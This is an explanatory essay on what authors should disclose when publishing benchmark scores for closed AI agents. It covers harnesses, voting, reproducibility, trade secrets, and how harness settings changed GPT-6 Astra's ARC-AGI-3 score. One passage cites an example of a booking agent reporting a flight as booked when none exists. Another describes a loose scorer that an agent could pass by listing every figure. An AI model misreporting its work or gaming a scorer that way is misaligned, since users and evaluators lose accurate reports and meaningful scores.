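# What to disclose when publishing benchmark results for proprietary AI systems

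## The parts of an evaluated AI system and what it means to reproduce a result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Companies and researchers run AI systems on benchmarks and publish the scores, which other people use to compare products or to judge how fast the field is moving. Many of these systems are proprietary, or closed, meaning that customers can use the product but its owner does not publish the code, the prompts (the written instructions given to the model) or the weights (the numbers the model acquires in training). Readers of the score therefore cannot inspect the system it measures. The problem of disclosure for closed systems is to decide how much the authors must describe for the score to be meaningful, and how much they can withhold without making it meaningless.

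The problem was smaller when tests covered only a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes those tests as needing a prompt, a response and some grading logic. The commercial systems of 2025 and 2026 are often agents. In an agent, the model's output can contain a request to use a tool, such as a web search. Ordinary software runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, perhaps many times for one task. This surrounding software is called the harness or, by some researchers, the scaffold.

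Definitions of the harness differ slightly. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as part of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions that must all hold while the system runs: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of what the model sees; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. Under this definition, a program that only forwards a question to a model and prints the reply is not a harness. The broader definition is more useful for disclosure, because anything outside the model that can alter an answer can alter a score.

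*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness formally. The state sₜ at step t consists of the history so far, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. A procedure C builds the context cₜ = C(sₜ) from this state, and the model m receives that context as text. The model responds with an action aₜ, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on cₜ. Because the model has no access to sₜ itself, a fact that C leaves out cannot influence its next action. A procedure U carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state to sₜ₊₁, and a procedure T determines whether to stop. The harness is the triple h = (C, U, T). The score depends on the whole run, so it is a property of the pair (m, h) and not of the model or the harness alone.

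### One question on its way to a score

Suppose a company sells Tally, an agent that answers questions about company accounts, and reports that it got 71 of 100 questions right on a benchmark. One of the questions is how much a shipping firm's fuel costs rose from 2023 to 2024, and it comes with two of the firm's annual reports. The answer in the key is $4.2 million.

The question comes from an evaluation harness, the benchmark's own software for handing out tasks and grading the responses. Barbaste and colleagues distinguish an evaluation harness, which wraps an agent to test it, from an agent's harness, which wraps a model to make it act. If the benchmark is public, anyone can read the question. Only Tally's maker knows whether the question went to the product that customers use or to an internal build.

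Tally's harness puts 900 words of private instructions before the question, including a rule to trust audited tables over the chairman's letter, and adds descriptions of the available tools. Customers see none of this. The harness then sends the assembled text to a model. Tally names one model on its website, but the harness uses that model only for planning and a cheaper one for reading pages. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026), a study from the business-software company SAP, reports a similar arrangement in a real system, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the fast one. A developer may disclose a model's name but withhold the exact version, the temperature (a setting for how much chance enters the choice of words) and the amount of reasoning allowed.

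Tally also has tools to search the reports, open a page and do arithmetic. Its screen shows a line such as "searching" while it uses them, so a customer can make a fair list of them. The customer cannot see that the search returns only the eight best passages and that the table of 2024 fuel costs ranks ninth, so the model never receives it. Memory is even harder to observe. When the accumulated text grows too long, the harness replaces older pages with a summary. If the summary omits the 2023 figure, the final answer will be wrong, and the customer will not be able to tell whether the model misread the figure or no longer had it.

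Orchestration is the part of a harness that divides the work among steps, tools, models or agents. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists starting subagents, handoffs between them and routing subtasks to different models as parts of orchestration. In Tally, one model call splits the question into a lookup for each year, two reader agents work in parallel, and a last call subtracts. The reader for 2024 returns nothing because of the ninth passage, so the harness rewords the search and tries again, up to four times. An outside user notices these retries only as a longer wait. The limit of four is a heuristic, a rule that someone set by hand or tuned on examples.

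Tally in fact goes through all this three times and gives the answer on which two runs agree; if all three differ, it gives the one with the most page references. The customer sees one answer. How much hangs on this step is easy to work out. Let each run be right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A single run then scores 70%. At least two runs of three are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, about 78%, so the vote adds eight points or more with no change of model. Anthropic defines two further measures that a developer might report: pass@3, which counts a question as solved if any of three runs is right, and pass^3, which requires all three. Here they come to 97% and 34%. All four numbers are true of one system. (Real runs are not independent, since a hard page is hard every time, and that narrows the spread.)

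The reply goes back to the benchmark, where a scorer extracts the amount and accepts anything within 1% of the correct answer. A reply of "Costs rose from 38.1 to 42.3 million" implies the right answer but doesn't state it, so the scorer marks it wrong. The developer may not have access to this step. In *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing EEG recordings, the evaluator keeps the correct answers, the scoring code and the instructions for the program that extracts results from a report, and the tested system receives only the task and its files.

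The published result is just "71%". *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes through the same sequence, from building the context to the stopping rule, and observes that every step is a harness decision, yet the score is published under the model's name alone. Changing the harness has moved a single model's score by more than ten points.

### Describing such a system

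Tally's maker stores a trace (also called a transcript or trajectory) of every run, so it can look back at a failed question. A trace is the step-by-step record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results. It differs from an outcome. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Outsiders can sometimes record their own traces. Wang and colleagues put a recording proxy between five harnesses and the models they called, which worked because those harnesses let the user supply the model. Outsiders can't do this with Tally, because it runs on its maker's servers.

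An architecture description of Tally would fit in a sentence or two: a planner splits the question, readers search the reports in parallel and retry on failure, and a vote among repeated runs picks the answer. Somebody building Tally would also need the implementation details, such as the 900 words, the eight passages and the tie-break by page references. The SAP study gives a good real example of an architecture description. A planner draws up a graph of steps. An executor sends each step to a specialist agent, and a model judges the reply and chooses to continue, retry or interrupt. When a budget of agent calls runs out, the run pauses at a checkpoint where the plan can change. The study also prints the planner's prompts, which goes well beyond architecture. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes eight headings for such descriptions,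 including orchestration, memory, tools, permissions and the handling of retries, and argues that public disclosure under them need not expose source code or private prompts. The line between architecture and detail is not sharp, though. Voting is part of Tally's architecture, while the use of three runs rather than thirty looks like a detail, even though it affects the score.

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system and repeats the test to measure what that part contributes. Tally's maker could switch off the vote and run the 100 questions again, but a customer can't switch off parts of the system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after users complained about the company's coding agent, describes a real ablation. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to see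 what each line did. They found that an instruction to keep replies short had lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

### Reproduction, replication, verification and interpretation

Different disciplines have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other teams have obtained again, and in 2020 it swapped its definitions of the two words to agree with other sciences. Since ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result counts as reproduced when a different team gets it with the original team's artifacts, such as code and data, and as replicated when a different team gets it with artifacts it made itself. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting the same result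 from the same data and code, and replicability as getting a consistent result from new data on the same question. Someone who rebuilt Tally and got the same result on the original 100 questions would have replicated it under the ACM's definition but would meet neither of the National Academies' definitions, because the code would be new and the questions would not.

For closed systems, it is clearer to distinguish exact reproduction, in which someone runs the same system on the same test and gets the same result, from independent replication, in which someone builds a comparable system or test from the published description and gets a similar result. Exact reproduction requires access to the system, and it can fail even with the original code. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started from 85 papers on language models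 at two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI's models and came with research artifacts, but only five of those were complete enough to run. None of the five reproduced in full, though two seemed partly reproducible. The sample is small, but these were the favourable cases because they had working code.

When a repeated evaluation gives a different score, one likely cause is a change in the hosted model. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) warns that a hosted model's outputs can change without notice while its interface stays the same. Scores can also differ by chance, which is why the ACM's definitions require agreement "with stated precision". If Tally's maker publishes 71% without giving the spread over repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a later score of 67% confirms it.

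Verification requires less. It means that someone other than the authors confirms that the reported result occurred as stated. For example, an accountant could sit in the office of Tally's maker, watch the 100 questions go in and count the right answers without reading any of the prompt.

Interpreting a score means knowing what it is evidence of. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers often naively read scores as task performance. Psychologists have worked out a long list of conditions for that inference. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lends some support to the criticism, having reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps on this point.

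A result can be interpretable without being reproducible. In *More Context, Same Budget*, Nguy (2026) compared two ways of filling a fixed text budget with evidence for a question. One continues down a ranked list, while the other uses part of the budget for items linked to those already chosen. Over 7,405 questions, the linked method recovered the complete evidence for 58.3% and the plain list for 34.5%. A reader knows what Nguy counted, that both methods had the same ranking and budget, and that the result does not cover whether a model would then answer correctly. But nobody can rerun the study from the public materials, which omit the text collection and details of the allocation rule. An independent verifier recomputed the figures from stored outputs, which makes an arithmetic error unlikely but would not reveal a fault in how the outputs were produced.

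A bad scorer is enough to produce the reverse case. If the scorer for the fuel question accepted any reply containing "4.2", an agent that copied out every figure in both annual reports, and every difference between them, would pass on every run. Its stable score would be no evidence of skill at reading accounts. The study by Dhanyamraju and colleagues uses a similar scoring method. A model checks whether the expected fragments appear in the final answer, and, as they state, the measure does not penalize extra content that is invented or contradictory. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of its subject.

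A broken task can also produce a failing score that any laboratory could reproduce. Anthropic describes a flaw in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where a task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the checks covered only one location. According to Anthropic, when the strongest models score 0% over many attempts, the task is most often broken.

### Who is reporting

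A developer testing its own product has the traces, the prompts and the switches, and could disclose them all. But it may not know everything about the product. Tally's maker rents its models from another firm and cannot describe their training or be sure of noticing every update. A developer can also be wrong about its own software. In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code worse for some users, while the API, the direct programming interface to the model, did not change. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and added the instruction about short replies. By Anthropic's account, neither the staff's own use nor the internal tests reproduced the problems at first, and an internal-only experiment helped obscure the bug. The company has since promised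 that more of its staff will use the exact public build. A score from an internal build, even one published in good faith, may not describe the product that customers can buy.

An outside researcher with a customer's account has what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which means they can send queries and observe outputs but see nothing in between. Such a researcher can publish the questions, every answer, the visible settings, the dates and the number of attempts. The paper will lack Tally's prompt because the researcher cannot see it, not because they are withholding it. The dates matter because a product can change without notice. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning default in a message inside the product, so a careful user could have noted it down. The bug came with no notice, and only a date lets anyone work out afterwards whether a test ran between March 26, when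 the bug shipped, and April 10, when the fix did.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, adds that a tester who sees only outputs can confirm only the failures visible in them, so the measured failure rate is a lower bound. This holds unless the scorer also rejects good answers, as Tally's did with "from 38.1 to 42.3 million".

The maintainers of a benchmark know the tasks, the key and the scorer, and may keep the key private so that it does not leak into training data. What they know about a system depends on what they receive. Gertler and colleagues contrast SWE-bench, whose evaluator applies submitted patches (changes to a program's code) and runs the program's tests, with Terminal-Bench, which administers the tasks interactively. Maintainers who receive only a patch can certify that it passes, but they have to rely on the submitter's word about whether it was the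 only attempt or the best of ten. Maintainers who run Tally themselves through its public interface see what any customer sees, but they also hold the key.

One team can also hold two of these positions. Dhanyamraju and colleagues assembled both the agent systems and the 208 scenarios that tested them, drawing the scenarios from a sanitized set of SAP's business processes. The same people therefore held the private information about the systems and the test, and an outsider would need their help to check either.

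## Reasons for keeping implementation details private

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, gives the model's scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks but almost no information about how the company built it. OpenAI left out the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It promised further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of openness.

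OpenAI did not say which omission served which concern, so nobody could test its justification. A competitor could clearly have used the training method, but it is harder to see how anyone could have done harm with the model's size alone. That same month Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason for withholding details as competition. OpenAI disclosed more about its tests. It described how it ran the exams and searched the training data for overlapping questions, though readers had to trust the search because only OpenAI held the data.

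### Three reasons and what each one covers

Authors may withhold details to keep an advantage over competitors, to keep test questions out of training data, or to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. Each aim is a reason to withhold different information, and readers can't tell from a phrase such as "for proprietary and safety reasons" which aim applies.

Commercial advantage justifies withholding know-how that a competitor could use and does not already have. For Tally, the accounts agent, that might include the 900 words of private instructions, the search settings and the rule for retrying. Commercial advantage does not justify withholding facts that would not help anyone build a product, such as the date of the test, the number of runs per question, or whether the test used the public product. It also does not justify withholding bad results. If readers learn that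 Tally fails on half of all questions about leases, its maker may lose sales because customers know the product better, but competitors will not have learned how to build a similar product.

Protecting test items is mainly the concern of whoever maintains the benchmark. Questions and answers published online can end up in companies' training data, and a later model may then score well from memory. For this reason *PaperBenchX* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce scientific papers, has released only 12 of its 93 tasks, one for each research area. Three of the 12 come without their software because it needs a commercial licence. *PaperBenchX* does publish the number of tasks, the method of constructing them and the scoring formula. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise keeps 4,007 validation documents private but publishes its code and specifies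 the hardware and time limits. Maintainers can therefore keep test items private and still describe the test almost completely.

The need to keep test questions from leaking does not justify withholding details of the system under test, since publishing Tally's retry limit cannot leak a question. The exception is a prompt with worked examples copied from the benchmark, because publishing it would leak those items. The prompt's owner would still have to tell readers about the examples, because they undermine the score. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the maintainers retire the test, and a steady supply of new items makes secrecy less necessary. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to be rebuilt every year from new conference papers.

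Developers may withhold a component to prevent misuse if it would help someone do harm. Examples include a working software exploit, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, and the thresholds of a monitoring system. OpenAI gave this reason in February 2019 for holding back the largest version of its language model GPT-2. It released the model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A claim of danger is a prediction that evidence can weaken, so authors who make one should name the harm and explain how the withheld detail would contribute to it. This would be hard for an agent that answers questions about fuel costs. Unless the detail would help someone remove safeguards, it would also be hard for many products sold to the public, because a person with bad intentions can already use the product.

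Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, do not separate the commercial and safety reasons for withholding details. They fear that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can copy a model's abilities without its controls. They call their text both "trade-secret-safe" and "public-safe", and a single list of omissions contains commercial controls, system prompts and enforcement logic. They compare this to a public note on a cryptographic design that withholds operational secrets. But cryptographers since Auguste Kerckhoffs in the 1880s have aimed for systems that stay secure when everything except the key is public, so the comparison supports a much shorter list. Wei and Shu's omissions do not weaken any score, since they offer a theory and report no measurements, but the same omissions would weaken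 the scores in a benchmark paper.

### The commercial argument

For a product like Tally the commercial reason matters most, and authors seldom spell it out. The argument needs four premises:

1. The detail gives its owner an advantage over competitors.
2. Publishing the detail would transfer that advantage to them.
3. The owner's loss would outweigh the gain to readers.
4. The published claim does not need the detail.

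Premises 1 to 3 give the owner a good reason to keep the detail secret, but they do not entitle the owner to publish a score. If the score is meaningless without the detail, the owner can withhold both. The premises must also hold for each withheld detail. For example, Tally may contain valuable secrets, but its retry limit is not necessarily one of them.

The evidence that harness details give an advantage is mixed. Harnesses affect scores, as Zhang and colleagues noted, so a good one gives some advantage, but most of its code apparently does not contribute to it. Barbaste and colleagues collected the scores that developers had reported on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes. Mini-SWE-Agent, whose agent is about 100 lines long, scored at least 74%. Claude Code scored 72.7%, and OpenAI's Codex, which had passed a million lines by July 2026, scored 69.1%. These runs used different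 models on different dates, so the scores cannot be used to rank the products. But they suggest that most of the extra code serves other purposes, and Barbaste and colleagues name safety, user experience and extensions.

Sometimes a system's advantage lies in a few lines of expert knowledge. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to find a better one. They tested one of these, the open-source ShinkaEvolve, on packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With the default prompt, which contains expert hints, all three runs reached the best value ShinkaEvolve's makers had published. With a bare prompt, one of three did. On another problem, where lower is better, searching had improved the best known value only from 0.3523 to 0.3521,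 but a better mathematical formulation brought every method they tried to 0.3482. For coding agents, Barbaste and colleagues cite a study that points the other way. In it, new tools and long-term memory raised the score, while changes to the system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3 points. Tally's maker could run an ablation to find out whether the prompt is Tally's advantage.

### How much a description gives away

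Publishing implementation details transfers to a competitor, at most, the money it saves by building an equally good system with the published description rather than only from what is already public, including the product itself, plus the value of any time saved. That amount is small when the description is too thin to help much, or when the competitor could build the system cheaply without it. Publication does the most damage when the description turns an expensive project into a cheap one.

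Leaving out small details may protect a method after its main idea is public. The best early evidence on rebuilding methods from papers is Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), which reports his attempts to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He generally required his own code to confirm at least three quarters of a paper's claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. For 50 papers, he also wrote to the authors. He succeeded with 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Raff notes that a reply may also have raised his motivation, but the gap fits his recollection that a missing "minor" detail could make a big difference to the results. Papers that stated their hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training) were more likely to reproduce, while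 the release of code made no significant difference. Raff chose the papers by interest and did all the work himself, so the percentages may not carry over to other people.

A more recent case is AlphaEvolve, a program-rewriting system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 in a paper that described its parts but kept the code private. In *GigaEvo*, Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) built an open version from what they call a "necessarily high-level" description, making many design choices themselves. Their version came within 0.0001 of AlphaEvolve's result on a problem about placing points in a triangle and slightly beat it at packing circles. It did less well on kissing numbers, the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. In 12 dimensions it only recovered the known arrangement of 840 spheres, and only after the team replaced its open-weight model with one of Google's.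 In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) used another open system to match or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, but fell clearly behind on two autocorrelation inequalities.

Gideoni and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the description of AlphaEvolve is what let others match its results. One of their baselines, sequential sampling, asks a model for a batch of programs, shows it a random few of those that ran, and asks for another batch. It fits in a single file and never selects programs for quality. With $20 per problem, it matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems. The table compares some of their results with those of Khrulkov and colleagues.

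| Problem | AlphaEvolve | GigaEvo | ShinkaEvolve | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest triangle among 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0364 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63598 | 2.63590 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | not reported | 1.522 | 1.519 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | not reported | 402 | 438 |

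A competitor needed little of AlphaEvolve's design on the first two problems, so a description of it cannot have helped much. AlphaEvolve kept a wide lead on the kissing number, so a competitor might have learned something from its design there. Even that is uncertain, because Google's system probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. The published score also helped a competitor. Khrulkov and colleagues wrote the target of 0.0365 into their system's instructions for the triangle problem, which they could do only because Google had shown that the value was reachable.

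AI agents now do some of this rebuilding. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27% at replicating machine-learning papers, while people scored 41% on the same subset. The survey also warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would perform. In *PaperBenchX*, whose results date from October 2026, agents received a paper, a specification of what to reproduce and the scientific software. The graders then reran each submission from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed the 90% mark for a full reproduction on 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no tested agent achieved a full reproduction. Most of these papers come from fields such as photonics and chemistry, so an agent could understand the description and still fail to run an unfamiliar simulator.

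Salunkhe and colleagues studied something closer to a withheld harness by sorting 100 machine-learning papers according to what their authors had released. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers when it had code, data and weights, 27% when it lacked the weights and had to train the model, and 15% when it lacked the code. The groups contain different papers. The four models tested were also not the strongest available, so better agents would probably do better. The agents failed on most papers even when they had everything, so thin descriptions alone don't explain the 15%. In 63 of 400 runs, the agent wrote out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their computing budget.

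A competitor can also study the product itself. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organisation METR, an agent can run a program but cannot see its source code. It must write a replacement whose output matches the original's exactly, including on hidden tests. Import AI's *The bitter lesson for robotics* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, which the benchmark's makers estimated would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, that model led the early results with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The benchmark uses programs for tasks such as compression, where exact matching makes sense. Tally would be harder to copy this way because its answers vary from run to run and its intermediate steps are hidden.

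A competitor may need neither the description nor the product. Zhou and colleagues gave agents six hours to build a coding harness from scratch, offline and with only Python's standard library. They then compared each harness with Claude Code on five programming tasks, running three models inside each. The harness that Claude Opus 5.5 built, for about $85 in model calls, scored 0.468 against Claude Code's 0.438. None of the other ten agents' harnesses beat Claude Code. Opus's harness fixed three of six bugs where Claude Code fixed two, and with one fewer fix it would have scored about 0.40 and lost. Opus was also working inside Claude Code, so it could use that product's tools as an example. Even so, the result suggests that c, the cost of doing without a description, is falling for this kind of software.

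A plain description of an agent harness's architecture probably doesn't give away most of what secrecy protects, because so much of the architecture is already common knowledge. Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven coding agents they examined had to settle the design of the same seven subsystems, and they list 29 recurring design patterns with the products that use them. A competitor who reads that Tally plans, searches in parallel, retries and votes learns little that it could not have guessed. The expert hints, tuned values and record of what failed are worth more, and a description at that level contains none of them. But when the arrangement of parts is itself the discovery, a two-sentence description might save a competitor months, and the owner has a real case for withholding it.

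### A closed harness in the open

Claude Code offers something close to a natural experiment. In March 2026 a copy of its source code began to circulate publicly, and Barbaste and colleagues used that copy for their study. A community project called Claw Code rebuilt the architecture in Python and Rust. Its developers described it as a clean-room effort, which means writing new code from a specification instead of copying the old. Within days it gathered about 100,000 stars (readers' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stars measure interest in the rebuild, not whether it works as well as the original.

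Established competitors copied Claude Code too. Between April and July 2026, Codex adopted the exact names of Claude Code's hooks (points where a user's own commands can run), and OpenHands adopted Claude Code's plugin format. In the same period, the number of systems that load tool descriptions only when the model needs them rose from one to three. This is only weak evidence that disclosure transfers advantages. Outside developers have to know hook names and plugin formats to use the product, so competitors did not need the leaked code to copy them. Keeping features secret delays competitors by only weeks if the features would spread that quickly anyway.

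Vendors of coding harnesses disagree about how valuable secrecy is. OpenAI and Mistral develop theirs in the open. Google did the same with Gemini CLI, then announced a closed successor in May 2026. Barbaste and colleagues point out that a vendor can adjust its harness from its own servers on the day it releases a new model, an advantage that competitors don't gain from a leak. A competitor with a copy of the code has to keep it up to date itself.

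The leaked copy of Claude Code was also not much use as disclosure. Barbaste and colleagues call their analysis of it the weakest part of their study on reproducibility, because the copy was not an official release and the product had changed considerably by July. To know what produced a particular score, readers need the developer to say which version it ran.

### Loss, gain and what the claim needs

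Whether the owner's loss outweighs the readers' gain depends on which detail is disclosed. Disclosing that Tally answers each question by a vote among three runs would do its maker almost no harm, and it would let readers infer that a single run would probably score lower. Publishing the 900-word prompt might do the maker considerable harm, and most readers would learn little from it. A general claim of commercial harm is therefore not enough to decide both cases. The owner is also a poor judge of this tradeoff because it bears the loss while others get the benefit.

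Developers can reply that strict requirements would stop companies from publishing at all, leaving readers with less information than they have now. This is a serious objection to requiring full disclosure, but a weaker one to requiring facts that are little burden to disclose. It has no force when the score misleads without those facts, since readers are then better off with no score. Companies also gain attention and customers from publishing, so they can reasonably accept some burden in return. They can reduce it by showing the prompt to a reviewer in confidence, or by publishing the prompt once a newer version has replaced it.

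The last premise, that the claim does not need the detail, is hardest to defend when authors credit the result to a component they keep private. Readers can accept "Tally answered 71 of 100 questions" without seeing the prompt. They may need the prompt to assess "Tally's planning method finds answers in fewer attempts than its competitors", because the prompt could explain the difference. Judging by the circle-packing runs, someone who gave ShinkaEvolve the expert hints and a competing system only the bare problem would find ShinkaEvolve more efficient and wrongly credit its search method.

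### Trade secrets and California's redaction rule

Trade secret law protects only some implementation details. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's directive of the same year has a similar test. Tally's prompt would probably qualify, but the number of runs behind each answer probably would not, since a competitor seems unlikely to pay much for it. The US law does not treat reverse engineering or independent discovery as improper, although a customer's contract may forbid reverse engineering. As agents make it easier to rebuild systems, more details may no longer qualify because others can readily find them out.

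A company can be within its rights to keep an implementation detail secret, and trade secret law gives it a remedy against people who take the detail improperly. But that protection is no reason for readers to believe a score that depends on the detail, and they may be unable to interpret the score without it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates what AI companies can withhold from safety documents. Frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of each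 redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that follows this rule has to say whether it is withholding information to protect its business or the public, which OpenAI did not do in 2023.

SB 53 does not govern benchmark papers. Tally's maker rents its models and is not a frontier developer, and an ordinary benchmark paper from a frontier developer is not one of the documents the statute requires. Unless a conference, journal or leaderboard has its own rule, authors can leave out what they like without describing the omission or giving a reason.

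## How undisclosed harness settings change a score

On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests for AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same games. Without a description of the harness, a reader who saw only one of these scores could not have guessed the other.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a baseline from people who were new to the game. To reach 100%, an agent must finish every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.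 An agent that forgets a rule loses points for the moves it wastes rediscovering it, even if it finishes the level.

### One model in two harnesses

Astra writes private reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize's standard harness does not return that reasoning to the model on the next turn, so the model has only the notes it carried forward, which it had to select before it was clear what would matter. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the reasoning between turns. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

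The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores and running costs at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All the runs used the semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
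|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different rows because each is the best result in its column. At equal effort, the gap between the columns ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low setting. With the adapter, the choice of row changes the score little, but a company can still choose which score to report. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.9%, the score at high effort.

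The harness also affects what a reader would conclude about reasoning effort. In the standard harness, effort seems to matter a great deal, since scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. Low effort did worse than none, but that may be chance because there is only one score per cell. With the adapter, all six scores are within about three points of each other.

The higher-scoring runs also cost less. ARC Prize explains that Astra generally cost less at higher effort because it finished games in fewer actions, and this also seems to explain the cost difference between harnesses. But the adapter saved money even where both harnesses succeeded. TNW reports that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) and were about 3.66 times faster.

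### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

A table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, about eight times Sol's score, whereas its score in the table is nearly thirteen times Sol's. Comparing the two models under OpenAI's preferred settings would require a semi-private score for Sol with the adapter, which the table does not give.

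In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI states that it used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes do not specifically target the test. It doesn't name the settings there or say that Sol's score came from another harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage repeated the 99.9% and the 7.8% without the caveat. For the coding test FrontierCode, by contrast, OpenAI printed in full the few lines of extra instructions it had given Astra.

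The company had argued for its settings five weeks earlier, before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff, puzzled by Sol's low scores, reviewed the model's attempts. They found that the official harness discarded all private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit fits at most 42 grids, so in a long game Sol would no longer see its early moves.

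OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games through its own API, which retains the model's reasoning automatically when a developer sends back the identifier of the previous response. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI justifies these settings by saying that it trains its models with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so a test without retained reasoning measures a condition that few users of those products encounter.

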